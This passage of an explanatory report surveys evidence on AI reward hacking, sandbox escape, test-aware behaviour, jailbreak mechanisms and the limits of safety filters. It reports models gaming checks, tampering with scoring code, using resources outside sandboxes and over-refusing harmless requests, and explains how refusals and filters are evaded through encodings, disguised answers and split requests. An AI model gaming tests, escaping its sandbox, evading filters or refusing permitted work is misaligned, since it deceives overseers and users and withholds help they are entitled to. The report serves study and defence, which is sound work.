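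Gaps tended to be larger on bigger projects. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. The worst gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Still, people give stronger models bigger projects, so a stronger model may have a larger gap on the work it actually gets, even if it would have a smaller gap than a weaker model on the same project.

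Adding visible tests, an obvious remedy, had mixed results. On the database project, tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9. On the compiler project, richer tests widened the gap by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many demands on tightly connected code.

### Equal skill, unequal cheating

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests whether an agent will take a shortcut when it could do the task honestly. The tasks include processing data, investigating computer logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing lost records. An agent can skip a verification step, copy an answer from a nearby file, or alter the code that measures its performance. The benchmark checks each run's log for these actions, so a run with a correct answer can still count as an exploit.

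The study covered 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. This selection shows how loosely exploit rates follow skill:

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
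| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of runs and Opus 4.5 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more tasks than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used exploits less often. Among OpenAI's models, however, the rate was only 0.9% for GPT-4o, which came before o3 and had much less reinforcement learning on reasoning. Training therefore seems to matter more than capability. But the companies' models also differ in many other ways, and the samples are small enough that only large differences are informative.

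The hard tasks offer the same shortcuts as the standard ones but require more honest work. A typical honest solution took 23 commands and other tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, as the incentive calculation would predict when honest success takes more work. For the two Claude models that started at zero, the rise is too small to be statistically convincing by itself, but it fits the pattern across all the models. A zero exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore only weak evidence that a model won't exploit shortcuts on hard ones.

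The researcher also hardened the environment, for instance by moving answer files out of reach and protecting the scoring code. The same models' average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks they completed barely changed. An exploit rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, and a company can lower it without changing the model.

### Where the disagreement comes from

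Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. In the programming settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model cannot earn full marks honestly because one of the tests is wrong. Greater skill therefore cannot improve the score for honest work, and can only help a model notice the trick. SpecBench allows models to earn full marks honestly and rewards skill directly. The Reward Hacking Benchmark also allows honest full marks, and its results depend mainly on how developers trained the model and how hard the tasks are.

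A low rate of cheating can mean that a model is unable to cheat or that it is disinclined to, and the difference matters for predicting how the next model will behave. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the smallest model rarely used the planted loopholes, but it was also poor at predicting which programs the faulty tests would accept. A model from Meta's Llama 3 family predicted this best among several models of similar size, yet it used the loopholes in only 48% of its attempts, less than the other models with comparable training. The researchers suggest that its safety training partly restrained it. Such a model already knows how to cheat, so anything that weakens the restraint could lead it to cheat more often.

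*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models exploited gaps in simple grid-world games without any training on them. It also found that some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. When a model that misunderstands a task improves, its exploit rate may therefore rise even though its inclinations have not changed.

Size alone does not predict the rate either. Larger models hacked more in the experiments of Beigi and colleagues but less in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Even there, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two reward designs. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that researchers should not pool such rates or infer a general effect of scale from them. It asks researchers to report whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs they made, what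 they counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Most headline percentages are published without at least some of these details.

### From o3 to Mythos 5.2

Public concern grew in 2025, when models began to cheat in ways they could identify as cheating. In June of that year, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, reported that o3 had tampered with scoring code or looked up the answer that the scoring program had already worked out. It did so in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in more than 30% on a second set, where it could read the whole scoring function. On one task it cheated in every run.

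The AI agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, but when METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR used for the comparison. Even when the prompt said the work would help scientists with real research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 out of 20 attempts. People attempting METR's tasks could also earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

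Less than a year later, Anthropic had a more capable model that cheated less. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for programming problems that have no honest solution. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model to date, cheated on 37.5% of them, which is still high but below the 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

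A larger change came between two later models. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The newer model is also better at finding flaws in software, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop.

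*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model gets a routine job that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios. The main change is in what they do after reaching outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives a stricter count of only the cases where a model used an outside resource without reasonable grounds for thinking it was allowed to. That share was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models.

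Anthropic has not established why the newer models do better, but it suspects that training on examples and tasks about respecting boundaries helped. Clear instructions also work better than they did on o3. Describing the sandbox and its rules, along with other simple measures, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these percentages do not estimate how often models leave their sandboxes in ordinary use.

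### Models that suspect a test

A falling rate is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic looks for this during automated behaviour audits, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about which way these choices went or how much they changed.

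A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested, and the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. If Mythos 5.2 is similar, its test results look better than its behaviour in real use. But a model may also behave worse when it suspects a test, because it believes that nothing real is at stake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which investigated a real incident of this kind, advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

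METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR said that if blatant cheating stopped appearing, researchers would have to check more carefully whether the problem had gone away. The sandbox test is less vulnerable to undetected cheating than most tests, because its designers know what lies outside the sandbox and can record whether the model uses it.

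Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic criticism of this kind of evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including reward hacking and deception, on whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. No study got the top rating on the last criterion.

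Uuk and colleagues rated the concern about reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label for evidence that supports the concern but has serious limitations. They relied on two studies. In one, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. The models then rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of later cases, without having been trained to do so. Further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it, but no ordinary developer would set up that series of tasks. The other study found gaming in reasoning models but used prompts that may have encouraged it. Uuk and colleagues selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and stopped collecting them in August 2025.

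Their criticism applies more to some of the newer tests than to others. A multiple-choice question labeled with a high score for the wrong answer is very artificial. SpecBench asks for ordinary software, and the Reward Hacking Benchmark leaves files within the model's reach, much as public benchmarks do. The finding that cheating increases when honest work gets harder comes from the more realistic tests, while both realistic and artificial tests support the finding that reasoning training increases gaming.

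### Frequency, sophistication and damage

How often models exploit gaps has no fixed relationship with capability. Reinforcement learning on reasoning has tended to raise the rate, and so have harder tasks, while better-built environments have lowered it. In Anthropic's own tests, its newest models exploit gaps much less often than their less capable predecessors. Comparable results over time from other developers are scarce.

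More capable models probably exploit gaps in more elaborate ways, though the evidence comes more from individual cases than from measurements. O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect more capable models to be better at finding ways out of a sandbox. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately built settings that took little skill to exploit, so that they could compare weak and strong models, but those settings would miss more complex tricks. In 2025 o3 openly described its tricks, and the programs it wrote usually failed in obvious ways. Even then, METR found that telling a clever optimisation from a cheat could take expert knowledge of the task.

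The consequences of exploiting a gap depend on what the model can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that failures have become less likely, while the damage one could do keeps growing with capability and access. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in September of about 481 million transcripts, which found only four cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems and no other incidents of similar severity. Anthropic nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because such incidents had made it less certain. The number of agents also matters. The fall from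 39% to 3.1% is roughly thirteenfold, so a company running thirteen times as many agents in similar conditions would have about as many violations as before.

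## Why models trained to refuse still answer some forbidden requests

Refusal training, like a training score, reflects what developers want only in the cases it covers. Developers rely on the model to refuse similar requests that were not in the training data. The training leaves most of the model's knowledge from pre-training in place and makes the model less likely to use that knowledge when a request resembles the training examples.

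In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced the gaps in models' refusals to two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested this idea mainly on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models of the time. They could confirm it only indirectly, because the companies kept their training details private.

### Helpfulness against refusal

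Chat models are trained to predict likely text, to do what the user asks and to decline some requests. These objectives compete when they favour different responses. For example, a prompt may combine a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that the model can't follow if it refuses. Sometimes the training to answer outweighs the training to refuse, and the model answers the harmful request.

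Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing attacks with near-copies that lacked the conflict. One attack got GPT-4 to answer a quarter of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the attack's extra demands so that refusing no longer violated them, GPT-4 answered none of the requests.

Part of the conflict lies in the training objective itself. The kind of reinforcement learning behind GPT-4 rewards answers that people prefer but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. In simplified form, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

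p₀(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β),

where p₀ is its probability under the starting model and r is its reward. If a prompt makes refusal a thousand times less likely under the starting model, relative to answering, the reward for refusing has to rise by about 6.9β to keep the odds the same. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off, which is why Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to remove it.

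Developers can train against attacks they know about. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. Other attacks still worked. At least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each of the 32 requests. On another 317 requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

### Skills that outrun the safety examples

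Mismatched generalisation happens because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions in a format for which its safety training included no examples of refusal. Wei and colleagues found a clear case when they put harmful requests into a common text encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was usually not vulnerable because it could not interpret the requests. GPT-4 could, and it answered 34% of them.

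Gaps in refusal training can multiply as a model gains skills, because those skills can be combined. A model that handles 50 languages and 20 formats can receive the same request in 1,000 combinations, and ten more formats add another 500. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to filters outside the model, since they can't detect forbidden content in a format they can't decode.

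The best measurements come from testing models in different languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, but only 43.9% in languages with very little. They rarely refused harmless requests in either group, so they were still following instructions in the languages with little web text.

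Aziz and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in the common languages also distinguishes them in the rare ones. The signal was weaker in the rare languages, though, and often did not reach the level at which the models refuse. The researchers then adjusted the threshold, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and strengthened or removed the signal accordingly. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

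This explanation may not cover the languages with the least data. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also found models that registered harm internally and answered anyway, but in two of these languages the internal signal was close to useless by the later stages of processing. Recalibration cannot do much there until the model learns more of the language.

Results for larger and newer models are more encouraging but mixed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) put matching harmful requests in English and Korean to models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Korean versions generally drew less harmful answers. When the researchers removed the jailbreak tactics, the closed models still gave slightly less harmful answers in Korean, but the open-weight models gave less harmful answers in English. Korean is also far better represented online than the rarest languages.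 *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) still found generally weaker protection against jailbreaks outside English. Its two test models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. A difference that large suggests that developers can close much of the gap between languages if they work on it.

As models get better at reasoning, they can learn to infer an unstated aim but still answer harmful requests that they would refuse if the aim were stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same harmful aims when stated outright and when left for the model to infer. With short inputs, the models responded safely to all of the stated aims but to only 52% to 60% of the inferred ones. With long inputs, they responded safely to only 40% to 45% of the inferred aims. The models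 were good at inferring harmless aims of the same kind, so poor comprehension does not explain the lower rates. But the gap can narrow from one generation to the next, even as reasoning improves. With short inputs, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 76% to 92% of the inferred aims, compared with 17% to 27% for the older GPT-4.1.

### A refusal a few words deep

Safety training may change less of a model's behaviour than a test suggests, even for requests the training covers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes its answer one token at a time. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began 96% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases, and the Gemma chat model began 97% of its answers with a single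 stock refusal phrase.

The researchers then started the answers of the base models, which had no safety training, with a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary writing that a text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore get nearly perfect results by changing only the first few words of an answer.

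The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it opens without refusing, multiplied by the probability that it then continues harmfully. Suppose these are 90% and 80% before safety training, which gives 72%. If training cuts the first to 0.1% and leaves the second at 80%, the total falls to 0.08%, and harmful answers almost disappear from tests. But whenever something gets the model past the opening without a refusal, it still continues harmfully 80% of the time.

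Qi and colleagues found that the chat models they studied differed from their base models mostly in the first few tokens of their answers. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chance that the models would continue it rose from near zero to over 50%. A few small updates to the weights could also undo the refusals, and those updates changed the opening tokens most.

Safety training mainly changes the first words of a response because it includes few examples of recovering from a bad opening. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the bad openings it could learn to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest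 well, so training has little error left to correct there and its updates concentrate on the opening.

Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did so with examples that start as harmful answers and then turn into refusals, which made the model more robust against several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a different training method, which suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Such training can also build on a model's internal recognition of harm, which *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found grows stronger as a harmful answer goes on, although the model's ordinary output does not show this.

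Shallow refusal has not gone away. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as a known property of current models, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) responds by moving part of safety training into pre-training. However, most of the direct measurements come from small open-weight models, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns that these measurements do not show that safety as a whole is superficial.

### The refusal direction

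Researchers have also studied what produces refusal inside a model. As a model processes a request, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the models answered harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

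Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this, so the finding matters most for open-weight models. It also supports the idea that safety training left the models' knowledge intact and added a fairly simple control over it.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), examined 11 categories of refusal, including cases where a request was incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and many of the directions were only moderately similar. Suppressing the safety direction left a good part of the other refusals in place. But strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless.

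Newer models that reason before answering are harder to alter in this way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) suppressed the refusal direction in four of them. The models gave harmful answers more often, but the effect was less reliable than in older models, and scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal in the newer models seems to be more closely tied to their general abilities.

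### Reasoning from a written policy

An older chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model can work out what a request is for and whether a rule covers it before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of training models to do this. Earlier methods used written safety policies only to label examples, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. The new method teaches the model the text of the policies.

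OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model safety-related requests along with the relevant policy, and collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy. It filters out poor examples, removes the policy from the prompts, and trains the model on the remaining examples so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers, as judged by a second model that can read the policy.

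According to OpenAI, o1, trained in this way, was better than GPT-4o at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones, and the training generalised well to situations outside its examples. In one published case, o1 received a harmful request in an encoding much like those that had worked on GPT-4 in 2023. It decoded the request, identified the attempt to get around the policy and refused, so the decoding skill that had made the earlier attacks possible helped to stop this one.

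This kind of training seems to work better with more capable models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) gave reasoning models of different sizes the relevant policies and found that the larger ones produced safer responses. Fu and colleagues found that models refused more requests whose harmful aims they had to infer when they were allowed to reason for longer, although they still gave some unsafe answers.

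However, written reasoning does not guarantee careful judgement. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, and several answers from each line. Answers that shared a line of reasoning agreed much more often than answers that shared only the request, so the reasoning did affect the outcome. But in one small model, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome in the cases they examined most closely. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about policies, the decision formed more gradually.

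### Refusing too much

A model can avoid every forbidden answer by refusing everything, so developers also have to count needless refusals. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks, but it also refused a harmless request presented the same way. Models trained to reason over policies can make similar mistakes. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

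Even a reasoning model may judge a request mainly by its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gave detailed technical information about igniting fireworks when the request read like a calculation, but refused to give it when the wording sounded more suspicious. o3's training had focused on the user's apparent intent, which is often unclear in fields such as biology and computer security.

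For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. One score, *s*, measures how safe the answer is and another, *h*, how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = *h* × *s*.

A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe but curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.1, while a safe general explanation with *h* = 0.6 gets 0.6. Training therefore favours giving as much help as the policy allows, and it favours refusals that offer a useful alternative over those that don't.

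On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's reasoning model was more helpful than o3 and gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 when it was malicious. Among its unsafe answers to risky biology prompts, 14.7% could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also compared a pair that differed only in safety training. The new method made answers more helpful. It also made them safer when the user's intent was unclear, and otherwise changed safety little. On malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, the model trained with the new method was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse, though its mistakes were probably less serious.

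## What safety filters can and cannot catch

Companies add safety filters partly because trained refusals fail. A prompt that gets the main model to answer a forbidden request may not get past a separate filter. But filters, like the main model, learn from examples and can miss what the examples left out. They also have to find a few dangerous requests among a huge number of harmless ones.

### From text to score

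A filter scores each text on how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold that the company has chosen, software blocks the request or stops the answer.

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier that checked requests and another that checked answers as the model wrote them, so it could stop an answer partway through. To train the classifiers, the company wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block, and generated artificial examples from it.

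An answer can look harmless by itself but mean something else when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads both together. In tests by outside attackers competing for bounties, serious breaches per attempt fell by more than half, but the filter cost 50% more to run.

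To cut the cost, the researchers put a much cheaper check in front. A linear probe doesn't process the text itself. It uses the numbers that the main model computes anyway as it handles each token. If ψ is the list of those numbers, the probe's score is

*p* = σ(*w*·ψ + *b*),

where training sets *w* and *b*, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

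A single odd word could push the probe's score over the threshold, so the probe is trained on averages over 16 tokens. Some harmful answers also begin innocently. Because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm.

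In the final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block.

Anthropic hands flagged requests to Fable 5 over to a weaker model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 instead describes a filter that pauses the answer on the user's screen while a second model checks it. If the second model finds nothing harmful, the answer continues. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters may face a closer review, tighter limits or a ban.

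### The safety margin around Fable 5

Lowering a filter's blocking threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity filter to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this range of requests a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

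Cybersecurity is a difficult field for a filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic divides such requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use includes testing a network by breaking into it, which security professionals do with the owner's permission.
- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find.
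- Benign use includes debugging and fixing known flaws.

The filter is meant to block everything in the first two categories. It also blocks a large share of low-risk dual use, which overlaps considerably with the safety margin. An authorised break-in test differs from a crime in who does it and who permitted it, and a filter cannot verify either from the text. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer vetted professionals less restricted access.

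In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to a government order, and Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, most of them less capable, and all eight could do it. The company concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin.

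Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't indicate how well the filter would block a new one.

By contrast, Anthropic later loosened the biology filter, which blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. For the August update that cut handovers, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the filter.

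Changing a filter's threshold only trades missed harmful requests for blocked harmless ones, or the reverse, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic checked that the new biology filter still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research, but did not give a catch rate in its announcement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking less.

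### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 990 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its 100,980 flags are correct.

Catching more harmful requests hardly changes the share of flags that are wrong. Even if the filter caught 99.9% of harmful requests, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly half of its flags would be right.

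Anthropic has made progress on this. Its 2025 system refused 0.38% of live requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%. At that rate, it would flag 5,000 of 10 million requests. If 1,000 of the 10 million were harmful and the filter caught 990, about a fifth of the flags would be correct. The real proportion depends on how many harmful requests people send, which the company can't learn from the flags alone.

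Filters can flag harmless requests, which affects what a company can reasonably do after a flag. If a student's biology question is wrongly flagged, sending it to a weaker model does little harm, but closing the student's account would be much worse. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and other signs of malicious intent, but still calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool.

### When two layers fail together

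If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, they together miss only 0.01%, or one in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. In general, the share that gets past both is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, but the second misses 30% of those the first missed. Together they miss 0.3% of harmful requests, thirty times the 0.01% they would miss if their errors were independent. If both miss the same requests, the second filter adds no protection.

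Even a weak correlation between two filters' failures greatly increases how often both fail together. If each filter has a miss rate of *p* and the correlation is ρ, together they miss *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1% and ρ at 0.1, that is about 0.11%, about eleven times the 0.01% for independent filters.

Filters often miss the same requests because they were trained on similar examples, so a request unlike anything in one filter's training data is probably missing from the others' too. Attackers make the problem worse by searching for prompts that get past every filter. Miss rates measured on ordinary harmful requests may therefore be far lower than the miss rates against attackers.

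Companies try to make their layers of protection fail in different ways. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its filters. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. One filter was a probe, which reads the model's internal activations. Its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them had learned from the same data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

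Layers can also add false alarms. If either of two filters can block a request, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, together they may block nearly 2% of them. Anthropic's system avoids most of these false alarms by having the classifier check what the probe flags before blocking anything. But the classifier never sees a harmful request that the probe misses, so the probe has to err on the side of flagging.

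Dangerous projects usually take many requests, which helps the defender. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If a filter had a 10% chance of catching each of 50 exchanges, independently of the others, the attacker would have about a 0.5% chance of getting through all 50 undetected. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage because one technique can work throughout the project, so testers concentrate on finding them.

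### What the impossibility theorems leave open

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no filter can reliably judge what every text means. They started from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a particular way, unless all programs do or none do. This rules out a filter that recognises every malicious program. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but checking what real programs do is still difficult, for example in antivirus software.

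Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a consistent filter for texts of limited length has to block everything or nothing. They assumed that a model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user specifies, and that the filter has only the disguised answer, not the method for reversing it. Because they also counted a disguised text as harmful if the user could recover a harmful text from it, any text might be a harmful one in disguise.

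These assumptions may not hold. An exchange classifier also sees the request, which may reveal the disguise. Models also make mistakes when following complicated instructions. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised answers, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

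Filters can also miss harmful requests that are split into harmless pieces. A user may ask for each part of a malicious program in a separate conversation, and each part may have ordinary uses. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the harmful combination, however well it interprets the text. The user still needs to know or work out how the parts fit together.

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, where people manage risks they cannot eliminate. Developers can limit who has access. They can also restrict answers to an approved list, but that would make a chatbot much less useful. Another option is to monitor what users do over time. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has given its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk, so that the systems can catch misuse spread across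 conversations.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that sit outside the model they guard, have less computing power than it, and run much faster. This setup is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. The paper also assumes that some puzzles can't be solved without a certain amount of computing time, a common assumption in cryptography.

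There is a proof that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model and some source of harmful prompts exist such that no filter with less computing time than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The model has enough time to work out the request hidden in a prompt, but the filter does not.

Another of their theorems shows that some models could give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem applies when the harm itself is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex plan to cut a business's costs that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client.

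The theorems prove that such models can exist, not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had considered theoretical.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone. A probe reads the model's internal activity, so their theorems do not rule it out, but they do not guarantee that it will work either. An external filter can still be useful if the prompts that get past it are rare and hard to find.

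### How hard deployed filters are to beat

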